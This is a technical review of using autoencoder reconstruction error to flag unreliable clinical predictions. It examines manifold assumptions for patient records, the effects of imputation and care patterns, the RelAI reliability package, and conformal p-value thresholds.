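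The error of each feature can show a clinician what caused the total error. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend this check, and suggest asking medical experts whether the features behind the highest anomaly scores make clinical sense. Livernoche and colleagues describe a patient in a thyroid dataset who had low values for both T3 uptake and the protein that binds thyroid hormone, although a shortage of the protein normally raises the uptake. These two tests had the largest entries in the estimated gradient, and the signs of the entries showed which way each value would have to move to look familiar. The entries reflect only the network's estimate of what is normal, so a clinician can't tell from them whether the patient is ill, the chart is wrong, or the training data lacked such patients.

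## Which manifold assumptions hold for patient records

An autoencoder can recognize unfamiliar patients only if the records of familiar patients occupy a small part of the space of possible records. Researchers usually express this condition as the *manifold assumption*, the claim that real data lie on or near a *manifold*. A manifold is a smooth set of lower dimension than the space around it, such as a curve in a plane. Alain and Bengio describe how, on such data, a denoising or contractive autoencoder reproduces variation along the manifold and moves records that lie off the manifold back towards it.

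For patient records, the assumption combines four claims:

- records have few effective dimensions;
- they form one smooth, connected surface of constant dimension;
- the farther a record lies from the surface, the less familiar the patient is;
- the surface stays the same over time and between hospitals.

Some of these assumptions can hold while others fail. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives two examples showing that being low-dimensional and being a manifold are separate properties. Three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y, are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because the junction does not look like a piece of a line. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. The paper argues that most real data are low-dimensional but branch and vary in dimension.

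### Rules that link measurements

Each exact rule that links several measurements removes one dimension. A well-known example in intensive care is the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation. It links the acidity of the blood (pH), the pressure of carbon dioxide in it (pCO₂, in mmHg) and its bicarbonate (HCO₃, in mmol/L):

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(HCO₃ / (0.0307 · pCO₂)).

Any two of the values determine the third, so the three measurements have only two dimensions.

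Suppose a record contains a pH of 7.40, a pCO₂ of 60 mmHg and a bicarbonate of 16 mmol/L. Each value is plausible in intensive care. The pH is normal, patients with failing lungs often have a pCO₂ of 60, and patients with failing kidneys often have a bicarbonate of 16. But no patient can have all three values at once. By the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation, the pH should be near 6.1 + log₁₀(16 / (0.0307 × 60)) = 7.04, which is severe acidosis. A range check on each value would accept the record, whereas an autoencoder that had learned this relationship would fail to reproduce the record.

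In raw units, the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation, which relates pH, pCO₂ and bicarbonate, describes a curved surface. If the software first takes logarithms of pCO₂ and bicarbonate, the surface becomes a plane, which even a linear autoencoder with two units in its middle layer can learn.

How closely records follow the equation depends on the source of the bicarbonate value. A blood-gas analyser calculates it from the pH and pCO₂, so the three numbers satisfy the equation up to rounding. A chemistry laboratory measures total carbon dioxide in a separate sample, often drawn at a different hour, so records that use this value scatter around the plane.

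The amount of scatter affects a denoising autoencoder's error. Suppose familiar records scatter around a flat surface with standard deviation τ, and a new record lies at distance t from it. As with haemoglobin and haematocrit earlier, the ideal denoiser moves the record towards the surface by

t · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

If records do not scatter around the surface, the denoiser moves a record at distance t all the way back to it at any noise level σ. Its error is then t², the same as for a bottleneck autoencoder that has learned the surface. If the scatter is much larger than σ, the denoiser hardly moves the record.

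The small-noise theorem does not cover records that obey an exact rule, because the rule confines them to a surface. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that such data have no density in the usual sense, because a surface has no volume. Adding noise gives the records a density, but at distance t from the surface the gradient of its log has length t/σ², which grows without limit as σ shrinks. The reconstruction error is therefore the squared distance t² rather than σ⁴ times a fixed squared gradient.

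### Redundancy among 588 features

The intensive-care autoencoder of Ulmer and colleagues could not have learned the acid-base rule, because their 14 measurements include pH but neither pCO₂ nor bicarbonate. Two other rules do apply. The total on the Glasgow coma scale, which grades consciousness, is the sum of its eye, verbal and motor scores, and mean arterial pressure can be approximated from the systolic and diastolic pressures. These two rules leave about 12 of the 14 measurements free to vary.

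Feature engineering then adds a lot of redundancy. Ulmer and colleagues took their recipe from Harutyunyan and colleagues, who used it to turn 17 variables into 714 features for a logistic regression. For each variable, the recipe computes the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of readings over seven periods, which are the full 48 hours and the first and last 10%, 25% and 50% of them.

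The statistics for the two halves of the stay determine all six statistics for the full stay, apart from the effect of a reading exactly at the midpoint. The number of readings is the sum of the two counts, the minimum is the smaller of the two minima, and the mean is the average of the two means, weighted by the number of readings. The maximum, standard deviation and skew can also be calculated from the halves. So 14 × 6 = 84 of the 588 features add no information.

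Other relations among the features are inequalities, such as minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum. This rules out many records without removing a dimension, because all three values can still vary freely within that order. An autoencoder is poor at detecting small violations. A minimum heart rate of 82 with a mean of 80 is impossible, and one line of code would catch it, but the record is only a few beats from a possible one, so its reconstruction error can be small.

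Engineered features preserve only some of the rules that relate the raw measurements. If nurses always chart the three coma-scale parts and the total together, the mean total equals the sum of the three means, but the minimum total can be higher than the sum of the three minima because the parts can reach their lowest values at different times.

Arithmetic relations between features alone therefore leave around 500 dimensions. A middle layer of 15 units can describe familiar patients well only if illness and treatment make most of the remaining features vary together, and whether they do has to be measured.

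### Measured dimensions of clinical tables

The *intrinsic dimension* of a dataset is roughly the smallest number of coordinates that describes its records with acceptable accuracy. Few measurements have been published for clinical tables, and none covers an intensive-care database. Golovenkin, Bac and colleagues (2020) measured two tables in *Trajectories, bifurcations and pseudotime in large clinical datasets*. One has 123 variables for 1,574 heart-attack patients at a hospital in Krasnoyarsk, Russia, after sparse records were removed. Most nonlinear estimators put its dimension between 10 and 15, while methods based on principal component analysis (PCA) gave much higher values. The other table has 22 variables for about 99,000 hospital stays of patients with diabetes, and the estimators' consensus was 6, excluding outlying values.

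Both results support the claim that patient records vary along few dimensions, with some reservations. Golovenkin and colleagues filled in missing values before estimating the dimension, which can lower the estimate because a value computed from other variables adds no dimension. Only 2.5% of the entries in the heart-attack table were missing, but in the diabetes table one blood test, HbA1c, had no result in 83% of the records. Most of the heart-attack variables are also yes-or-no entries, which are poorly suited to estimators designed for continuous data.

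Intrinsic dimension estimators often disagree even on cleaner tables. Bac, Mirkes and colleagues (2021), in *Scikit-dimension*, ran 19 of them on a collection that included 499 general-purpose tables, all numeric and without missing values, so few hospital tables would have qualified. One common factor explained 42.6% of the variation in estimates across tables, and a second, which mostly separated PCA-based methods from the rest, explained 21.3%. When they duplicated every column of a table, most estimates hardly changed, but some PCA-based ones changed a lot. The 588 intensive-care features contain many near-duplicates, so those methods would be unreliable on them. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, found that noise, curvature and sample size all affect the estimates.

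Bac and colleagues expect the usual difficulties of high-dimensional data, such as distances that barely differ between near and far records, when the dimension is much larger than the natural logarithm of the number of records. That logarithm is about 10 for the 21,139 stays in MIMIC-III, so an estimated dimension of 10 to 15 would be borderline.

The dimension of the surface also affects how wide the middle layer should be. A flat surface of dimension *d* needs *d* units. A curved one may need more, because some curved surfaces, such as a sphere, cannot be flattened without tearing, but 2*d* + 1 units are always enough. Fifteen units are therefore enough for any surface of dimension 7, but a curved surface of dimension 10 could need up to 21, and one of dimension 15 up to 31. Ulmer and colleagues' search over settings chose 15 units for both MIMIC-III and eICU. This is weak evidence about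 the dimension, because the result also depends on which widths the search tried.

### How missing values break up the surface

Hospital records have many gaps because clinicians order only the tests they think a patient needs. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, routine panels rarely included all 39 of the blood measurements studied. Most networks need a complete list of numbers, so developers fill the gaps (*imputation*), often with each feature's average.

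*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) describes how imputation places all records with the same pattern of missing variables on a surface whose dimension is the number of observed variables. With three variables, complete records fill the space, records with one missing value lie on a two-dimensional sheet, records with two missing values lie on a curve, and records with no data all land on one point. Filling gaps with each variable's average makes every sheet flat and every curve a straight line. Each pattern can have its own surface, so 14 measurements can produce 2¹⁴ = 16,384 surfaces, almost as many as there are patients in the MIMIC-III cohort.

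Far fewer patterns occur in practice, because clinicians order tests in groups. In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) trained models on MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston database, to predict whether a variable was missing, using the patient's other variables. The AUROC was above 84% for seven of the nine variables with gaps, and it reached 98% for sodium and 99% for urea. They attribute part of this predictability to standard blood panels. The panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result almost never lacks a sodium result.

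The number of dimensions varies between patients even without imputation. If a nurse takes only one temperature reading in the first 10% of the stay, the minimum, mean and maximum for that stretch are equal and the standard deviation is zero, so one number determines all the statistics. Two readings give two dimensions, and five or more give five. Closely monitored patients therefore occupy a higher-dimensional part of the space.

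Golovenkin and colleagues modelled each table of patient records as a branching tree rather than a single smooth surface, with patients starting from a mild state and diverging towards different outcomes. The heart-attack tree explained 52.4% of the variance, about as much as five principal components (54%) and twice as much as two (25.9%). This fit makes branching plausible, but it does not test a tree against a smooth surface, because they chose the tree in advance.

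*Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections* (2026) describes a test by Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan. It uses a large sample to decide whether the data lie near a manifold of a given dimension that has limited volume and does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. Mean-imputed records violate the last condition because the flat pieces they lie on all cross at the average patient. The paper also describes a looser "variety hypothesis" that allows crossings. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) allows several pieces of different dimension, but they must be separate.

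These methods have mostly been applied to images and other non-medical data, and there seems to be no published test on hospital records. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) rejected the hypothesis that the vectors language models use to represent pieces of text lie on a smooth surface. The paper cautions that a rejection does not show what kind of irregularity the data have. A positive result would also have limits. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) derives two guarantees from finite data, but neither establishes that the data lie exactly on a manifold.

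### What mean imputation does to the error

Imputation can change the reconstruction error, as the two red-cell measurements from earlier (correlation 0.95, σ = 0.1) show. Suppose a patient's haemoglobin is 1.5 standard deviations above average and nobody measured haematocrit. Mean imputation turns the record into (1.5, 0). If every training record was complete, the ideal denoiser gives this record an error of 0.031, which is 22 times the average, because a haematocrit of 0 is very unlikely with haemoglobin that high. The imputation therefore causes a false alarm. Filling the gap with the most likely value, 1.43, would give an error of 0.0002.

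The opposite problem arises if the training data contain imputed records as well. Suppose one training record in five lacks haematocrit and has the average filled in. Records on the line where haematocrit is 0 are then common in the training data, and the denoiser's error at (1.5, 0) falls from 0.031 to 0.0002. The autoencoder should flag a patient whose *measured* haematocrit is average despite a high haemoglobin, because that value is 4.6 standard deviations from what the haemoglobin predicts, but the low error now makes this patient look familiar too.

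Le Morvan and colleagues proved that almost any way of filling the gaps still allows the best possible prediction, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model. Their proof relies on being able to tell from a completed record which entries were missing. In theory this is possible because measured values almost never equal the filled-in value exactly. A denoising autoencoder can't do this reliably, because the noise hides the difference between the filled-in value and a measured value near it. Imputation can therefore degrade the autoencoder's warning signal even when it doesn't harm the prediction model.

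In the MIMIC-II data that Chen and colleagues studied, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Mean imputation gave all of them the value 323.6. Clinicians had often skipped the test because the patient's oxygen level looked fine, so the true ratios were probably much higher. Patients with a measured ratio near 323.6 had impaired lungs and a higher risk of death, but the model learned from the imputed patients that this value was safe. An autoencoder trained on the same table would treat 323.6 as the most typical ratio. The more advanced imputation methods that Chen and colleagues tried also filled in values that were too low, though over a wider range.

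Mean imputation also breaks arithmetic rules. Suppose a patient's temperature never rose above 36.5 °C and nobody took a reading in the last 10% of the stay. The software fills in the maximum for that period with the average across patients, which might be 37.2 °C, higher than the maximum for the whole stay.

### Empty records

After mean imputation, a record with hardly any data is close to the average patient, which autoencoders reproduce well. A linear autoencoder's squared error cannot exceed the squared length of the standardized record, and filled-in entries add nothing to that length because their standardized value is zero.

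Suppose an ordinary patient has a mean error of 0.3, or 176 summed over the 588 features. A patient with only heart-rate readings has 42 observed features, whose squares add up to about 42 on average. Even if the network reproduced none of them, the mean error would be only 0.07. All 42 would have to be about two standard deviations from average for the record to reach an ordinary patient's error. A patient with almost no recorded data would therefore seem more familiar than most.

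This calculation assumes that the software also fills in the number of readings. If it instead leaves a count of zero as zero, the 91 count features of the other 13 measurements stay below average, which may reveal that the record is empty.

One remedy for missing values is to add a yes-or-no indicator for each variable that marks whether its value was missing, which *Imputation for prediction* (2024) describes as common practice. A network can then distinguish a filled-in haematocrit from a measured one. Software can also compute the reconstruction error over the observed entries only and give no result for a record that has too few of them.

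In *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018) compared five ways of handling gaps in new records, but did not test them on autoencoders. They predicted from their analysis that filling in the most probable value would work better than filling in the mean, and their experiments with three other types of detector largely supported this. Averaging over all possible values of the missing entry worked surprisingly well for a detector that estimates the density directly.

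Better imputation methods, such as the one in *Missing Data Imputation under Manifold Hypothesis* (2026), use the relations among variables to decide which values are plausible. The values they fill in have low reconstruction error because they lie close to the learned surface by construction, so only the error on measured entries can be evidence that a patient is familiar.

### Charting errors and unfamiliar patients

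The acid-base equation holds for every living patient, including one with a disease that the training data lacked, so a record that breaks it is evidence of a recording problem. With a pH of 7.40 and a pCO₂ of 60, the bicarbonate should be about 37. Many patients with chronic lung disease have values like these, because their kidneys retain bicarbonate to compensate for the carbon dioxide. If the record instead shows a bicarbonate of 16, someone may have mistyped 36, or the value may come from a blood sample taken hours earlier.

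The residual does not identify the wrong entry. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for pH and for the logarithm of bicarbonate, and 0.12 for the logarithm of pCO₂, the nearest record that obeys the equation has a pH of 7.30, a pCO₂ of 42 and a bicarbonate of 20. An autoencoder that had learned the rule would change all three values, although only the bicarbonate was wrong, and the reconstructed bicarbonate would still be far from the true value of 36. The squared error is 3.8, which adds only 0.006 to a mean over 588 features.

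A flag for a charting error can be useful, but it calls for a different response than a flag for an unfamiliar patient. The clinician should check the value and run the model again. If the software tests the known rules before it runs the autoencoder, it can report which rule the record breaks. The remaining reconstruction error will then depend more on the patient.

A medically ordinary patient can also lie far from the surface. Chen and colleagues describe a pneumonia dataset in which 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, and the software had coded the missing values as zero. Clinicians had recorded heart rate only when it was abnormal, so no patient had a value between 38 and 125. An autoencoder trained on this table could have a very large reconstruction error for a heart rate of 80. Flagging that patient would be justified in one sense, even though the heart rate is normal, because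 the prediction model added to the estimated risk of death for heart rates in this range.

An unfamiliar patient can also lie on or near the manifold, in a region with few training patients, because the measurements of someone with a new disease usually still follow the rules of chemistry and arithmetic. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that simple density models missed some patient groups because those groups were scattered among the training patients, even though many feature values differed. A bottleneck autoencoder is especially prone to missing such patients because its error doesn't depend on how many training patients lie nearby.

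### Traces of care in the record

Patient records reflect the decisions of doctors and nurses as well as the state of the patient's body. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, simply having an order was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

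Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than that of patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count at 4 pm. Doctors seldom order the test at 4 am unless they are worried about the patient. The association between the time of the test and survival weakened when the researchers accounted for whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic, but it did not disappear.

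The amount of data in a record depends on illness too. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in New York (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014). The sickest of the groups they compared had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. Mean imputation would therefore fill in more values for healthier patients, placing them nearer the centre and giving them lower errors, so the error may partly measure how ill a patient is. Researchers have mistaken such patterns for biology before. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients first looked like an effect of the body clock, but later work traced it at least partly to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

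An autoencoder trained on these records learns the hospital's routines along with the patients' physiology. In the intensive-care data, the 98 counts of readings depend most on those routines. Suppose another hospital's patients are physiologically the same, but its nurses chart every measurement less often, so that all 98 counts are three standard deviations below the training average. If the network can't reproduce the change, it adds 98 × 9/588 = 1.5 to each patient's mean error, five times the ordinary error of 0.3. If the training patients already varied in how closely nurses monitored them, the network may have learned to reproduce that variation, and the error would rise much less.

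The move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes changed hospital records in a similar way. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) measured how such drift affected prediction in MIMIC-III between 2002 and 2012. With raw features, the AUROC for predicting death in intensive care fell by as much as 29 percentage points. With features that combined related items by hand, it fell by at most 6 points. Both analyses used the same patients, so much of the original loss came from how the hospital recorded them. Grouping features this way should also make an autoencoder's error more stable over time. However, the groupings were specific to MIMIC, and another hospital's record system would need new ones, drawn up with clinical experts.

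The acid-base equation and the arithmetic of the coma scale are the same in every hospital and every year, but testing habits, coding rules and monitoring schedules differ. If reconstruction error rises when a model is moved to a new hospital, the cause could therefore be a different mix of patients or different routines. Comparing the error in test counts with the error in measured values would help a developer tell these apart, though imperfectly, because sicker patients also get more tests.

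The table gives a verdict on each claim.

| Claim | Verdict | Consequence for the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Records have few effective dimensions | Probably true, but only two clinical tables have published estimates (6 and 10–15) | The autoencoder can detect broken relations, though one broken relation barely changes a mean over hundreds of features |
| Records form one smooth surface of constant dimension | False after imputation, and doubtful before it | Nearly empty records get low errors, and real contradictions can pass as filled-in values |
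| Distance from the surface measures unfamiliarity | Partly true | A high error may come from a charting error, and an unfamiliar patient on the surface can get a low one |
| The surface stays the same over time and between hospitals | True for chemistry and arithmetic, false for patterns of care | The error can rise for every patient when routines change, even if the patients do not |

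## From reconstruction error to a reliability flag

Clinicians can't act on a reconstruction error by itself, so the software compares it with a threshold and shows a yes-or-no warning, the *flag*. Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2024) built a complete system of this kind, the Python package RelAI, described in *Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. RelAI checks the density principle and the local fit principle, and it replaced an earlier method from the same group at the University of Pavia.

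### The 2022 method

Nicora and colleagues had checked the density principle one feature at a time. Their method finds the training patients at the borders of each outcome group on every feature. It then counts the features on which the new patient's value lies outside those borders. If this happens on m_out of m features, the patient's density reliability is

1 − m_out / m.

A patient outside the borders on 1 of 2 features gets a score of 0.5. For the local fit principle, the software finds the training patients nearest to the new one and computes the model's accuracy on them. It marks the prediction as reliable only if both the score and the accuracy pass their thresholds.

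Nicora and colleagues tested the method on predictions of death in intensive care. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, only on men and tested it on 2,273 women and 893 men. The method rated 45% of the predictions reliable and flagged the rest. All the predictions it rated reliable were correct. (One table omits ten deaths that the model failed to predict, but according to the text, every error was in the flagged group.) Only 8 of the 1,424 patients with predictions rated reliable died, so always predicting survival would have been right for 99.4% of them. The method flagged the predictions for the other 470 patients who died. It rated 44% of the predictions for women reliable and 47% of those for men, so it hardly responded to the absence of women from the training data.

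Two weaknesses of the method led to RelAI. It ignores correlations, so it would accept the earlier patient with high haemoglobin and low haematocrit, because each value is ordinary on its own. It also needs the training data wherever clinicians use the model, but hospitals may not want to share those records, even encrypted, and large training sets are impractical to ship. Only the local fit check needs the records, though, since a few numbers per feature are enough to describe the borders.

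### The autoencoder in RelAI

RelAI's density check has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the training set.
2. Train an autoencoder on the same training set.
3. Choose a threshold T for the mean squared reconstruction error.
4. For each new patient, compute the classifier's prediction and the reconstruction error, and flag the prediction if the error is above T.

The hospital needs only the trained classifier, the autoencoder and T, and the check works with any type of classifier.

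The autoencoder was trained without added noise or a penalty on sensitivity, so the theorem that links the residual to the log-density gradient does not apply to it. Peracchio and colleagues considered diffusion-based detectors, which add noise and then remove it, too slow for real-time use.

RelAI's autoencoder does not have to be a bottleneck either. According to RelAI's *Usage* guide, the default network's layers are wider than the input by 4, 8, 16 and 32 units, so 588 input features would give layers of 592, 596, 604 and 620 units. Such a network is large enough to copy any record, so the distance-to-a-surface interpretation doesn't apply. Whether it reproduces an unfamiliar patient badly depends on how training happened to shape it, which a developer can't predict from theory.

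Peracchio and colleagues justify the approach with a finding that very large autoencoders can memorize their training records as *attractors*, meaning that repeatedly feeding the network's output back into it leads to a stored record. This is weak support for the flag, because such a network can still reproduce other records well in a single pass. The finding also weakens the privacy argument, because someone who has a network that stores records this way might be able to recover some of them.

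### A proxy model for local fit

RelAI trains a second classifier, the *proxy model*, to predict where the original classifier is accurate, so that it can later check the local fit principle without the training data. The developer adds Gaussian noise to training records to create synthetic patients. For each synthetic patient, the software finds the k nearest training patients and computes the classifier's accuracy on them. It labels the synthetic patient reliable if this accuracy reaches a threshold, and unreliable otherwise. The proxy model, such as a decision tree or a small neural network, learns from these labels and later predicts them for real patients.

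The accuracy threshold is stricter than it looks when k is small. Peracchio and colleagues used five neighbours and a threshold of 0.85 in their simulation. Accuracy on five patients can only be a multiple of 20%, so a point counts as reliable only if the classifier is right about all five. If a classifier were right 85% of the time everywhere, with independent errors, it would be right about all five neighbours only 44% of the time. The labels would then mark more than half of the space as unreliable by chance. A proxy model may smooth out some of this noise.

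The opposite problem arises if the classifier has memorized its training patients. Its accuracy on them is then close to 100% everywhere, so the proxy model has almost no variation to learn from. Nicora and colleagues suggest looking for the neighbours in a validation set instead.

### The simulation

Peracchio and colleagues first tested RelAI on artificial data with two features and two overlapping outcome groups. They trained a random forest and the autoencoder on 800 points, and set the error threshold at the 98th percentile of errors on 300 validation points. The test set contained familiar points and 1,200 points from a shifted cluster.

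The autoencoder flagged 938 of the 1,200 shifted points, or 78%. Peracchio and colleagues argue that the other 262 were in areas that also contained training points, so they need not count as out-of-distribution. That is reasonable for the flag's purpose, though the points did come from a different distribution. The proxy model also flagged the region where the two groups overlap, as intended.

The table compares the classifier's *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two outcome groups, for trusted and flagged points.

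| Method | Trusted | Flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelAI | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.174 |
| 2022 method | 0.782 | 0.730 | 0.052 |
| Uncertainty of the random forest | 0.769 | 0.710 | 0.059 |

RelAI separates good predictions from bad ones better than the other two methods. But the methods can flag different numbers of points, and flagging more points can usually raise accuracy on the rest. The RelAI figures also combine both checks, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from the autoencoder. The simulation has only two features, so it avoids most of the difficulties of patient records, such as dilution over hundreds of features.

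### The multiple sclerosis study

The test on real data used patients with multiple sclerosis at the Mondino Hospital in Pavia. The classifier, a random forest of 500 trees, predicted whether a patient's disability would worsen, defined as reaching 3 or more on a standard disability scale at least twice within a year. Its inputs were demographics, early symptoms and a summary of past disability ratings.

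Peracchio and colleagues created a shift using the *diagnostic delay*. All 193 training patients and 65 validation patients had a delay of 500 days or less, as did 37 of the 202 test patients. The other 165 test patients had longer delays. The researchers hid the delay, and the closely related time since onset, from both the classifier and the autoencoder, so the autoencoder could detect the shift only through its traces in the other features. They trained the autoencoder for 10,000 passes through the data and set the threshold at the largest error of any training patient.

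RelAI flagged 140 of the 202 patients on the density check alone. The flagged patients had a median delay of 1,476 days, compared with about 870 for the trusted ones (p = 0.038). The classifier did poorly on the test set as a whole but considerably better on the trusted patients. Peracchio and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a shift even without the variable responsible for it.

The counts support a much weaker conclusion. The trusted group's median delay is above the 500-day limit of the training data. RelAI flagged only 140 patients, so it must have trusted at least 25 of the 165 shifted patients. The published quartiles raise that minimum to 46, because a quarter of the 62 trusted patients had a delay below 563 days and the rest were therefore above 500. At most 16 trusted patients were familiar, so RelAI flagged at least 21 of the 37 familiar patients. The flagged group's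 quartiles set upper limits on how many shifted patients RelAI trusted and how many familiar patients it flagged.

| Test patients | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Delay above 500 days (shifted) | 165 | 105–119 (64–72%) |
| Delay of 500 days or less (familiar) | 37 | 21–35 (57–95%) |
| Living in towns | 108 | 58 (54%) |
| Living in rural areas | 65 | 56 (86%) |
| Living in cities | 29 | 26 (90%) |
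| Onset in childhood | 14 | 13 (93%) |
| Not Caucasian | 5 | 5 (100%) |

RelAI flagged most of the familiar patients, and it may have flagged them more often than the shifted ones. The flag was much more closely associated with residence than with the delay, possibly because towns were the most common category in the training data, which would give the other two categories larger reconstruction errors.

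RelAI flagged all five patients who were not Caucasian, three of them Hispanic and two Black African. This could be chance, since a random selection of 140 of the 202 patients would include all five about 16% of the time. Peracchio and colleagues suggest that such patterns could reveal unfairness in a prediction model. But if the pattern is real, the patients worst represented in the training data would also be the ones left without a usable prediction.

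The analysis seems to have changed before publication, so the preprint's exact counts may not be final. Like the preprint, the abstract of the 2025 journal version by Peracchio and colleagues reports higher accuracy for trusted predictions, but it links trust to sex, residence and eye symptoms. In the preprint, only residence of these three differed significantly between trusted and flagged patients (p = 0.083 for sex and 0.143 for eye symptoms).

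### Choosing the threshold

The two RelAI experiments used different threshold rules, which explains much of the difference in their false-alarm rates. If the autoencoder reproduced new familiar patients as well as it reproduces training patients, a new familiar patient would have a larger error than all 193 training patients only once in 194 times, a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In the multiple sclerosis study, the rate was at least 57%. The likely cause is overfitting, since 10,000 passes through 193 records can push the training errors far below the errors on new patients. The 37 patients may also have been unfamiliar in some respect other than delay.

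Another drawback of using the largest training error as the threshold is that it depends on a single patient. One badly mistyped training record can raise the threshold so far that the software flags almost nobody.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the validation errors avoids both problems, because the network has not trained on the validation patients and no single patient determines the threshold. The simulation uses 300 validation points and the 98th percentile, so about 2% of new familiar points should be above the threshold. Because the 300 points are a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 4%.

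RelAI's guide uses the 95th percentile in its example. It also offers a plot of the classifier's performance on validation patients at different percentiles, to help the developer choose. Nicora and colleagues automated a similar choice in 2022 by taking the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect validation predictions. Because the validation patients are all familiar, such tuning can show how errors relate to the anomaly score within the familiar population, but not for patients outside it.

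The guide's example also passes the validation patients to the autoencoder's training function, then sets the threshold on the same patients. If the function uses them to decide when to stop training, their reconstruction errors will be slightly lower than those of new patients, and the false-alarm rate will be higher than the percentile was chosen to give. Using a third group of patients only to set the threshold solves this.

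### Conformal p-values

With a separate group of *calibration patients*, a hospital can get an exact guarantee on false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study how to turn any anomaly score into a p-value for the hypothesis that a new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration patients. With n calibration patients, the p-value of a new patient is

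p = (1 + number of calibration patients with an error at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose a hospital has 999 calibration patients, and 11 of them have a reconstruction error at least as high as the new patient's. Then p = (1 + 11)/1,000 = 0.012. The software flags this patient if the hospital accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, but not if it accepts only 1%.

For a familiar patient, the chance that p is at most t is never more than t. The proof is short when there are no ties. If the new patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration patients, every ordering of the n + 1 errors is equally likely. The new patient's error is therefore among the k highest with probability k/(n + 1), and p ≤ k/(n + 1) exactly when it is. The argument does not depend on the shape of the data or the quality of the autoencoder.

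A p-value of 0.012 means that about 1.2% of familiar patients would look at least this unusual. It isn't the probability that this patient is familiar, which also depends on how common unfamiliar patients are.

The number of calibration patients limits how low a hospital can set the flag's false-alarm rate. With the 65 validation patients in the multiple sclerosis study, the smallest possible p-value is 1/66, or about 1.5%, so a flag set to a 1% false-alarm rate would never flag anyone.

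### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration groups a hospital might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that a hospital has only one such group, and an unlucky one can lead to too many false alarms for as long as the hospital uses it. If the software flags patients whose error is above the j-th highest of the n calibration errors, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters j and n + 1 − j. The table shows the range that contains the actual rate for 95% of calibration groups when the hospital aims for a 5% rate.

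| Calibration patients | Smallest possible p-value | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.5% | 1.0–10.7% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 2.8–7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.7–6.4% |
| 4,228 | 0.02% | 4.4–5.7% |

The last row corresponds to setting aside for calibration a fifth of the 21,139 intensive-care stays that Ulmer and colleagues used. With a database of that size, the calibration group adds hardly any error, but a small specialist clinic could get twice as many false alarms as it planned.

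With 1,000 calibration patients, a hospital that lowers its p-value cut-off from 0.05 to 0.037 can be 97.5% certain that its actual false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for all cut-offs at once. In their experiments, using these adjusted p-values sometimes meant detecting fewer outliers.

Testing many patients against the same calibration group makes their p-values depend on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If the calibration errors happen to be low, every new patient looks slightly more unusual. The effect on any two patients is tiny, but it adds up when a hospital combines the p-values of many patients to test whether its intake as a whole has changed. Bates and colleagues proved that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, then raises too many false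 alarms. If the hospital combines three times as many new patients as it has calibration patients, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%. They also showed how to correct the test.

The dependence matters less when the aim is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among all flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m patients, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k/m times the target rate, and flags the k patients with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still limits the false discovery rate, on average over calibration groups, when applied to conformal p-values. But it needs a large calibration group. To flag a single patient out of 100 at a target of 10%, the p-value must be at most 0.001, which requires at least 999 calibration patients.

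None of these guarantees concerns unfamiliar patients. The false-alarm rate would be correct even if the anomaly score were a random number, but the flag would then pick out unfamiliar patients no more often than familiar ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) therefore stresses the choice of score. Calibration removes none of the blind spots of reconstruction error, because an unfamiliar patient whose data the network reconstructs well still gets a high p-value and is not flagged.

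The choice of calibration patients also determines which patients count as familiar. Suppose a hospital buys a model trained elsewhere, and its own patients all have high reconstruction errors because its nurses chart less often. The software would flag most of these patients if it were calibrated on the original hospital's patients, but only about 5% if it were calibrated on local ones. Clinicians would be more comfortable with the local setting, but it hides that the prediction model is working on data unlike its training data. A hospital should therefore check how well the model predicts outcomes for its own patients before recalibrating locally.

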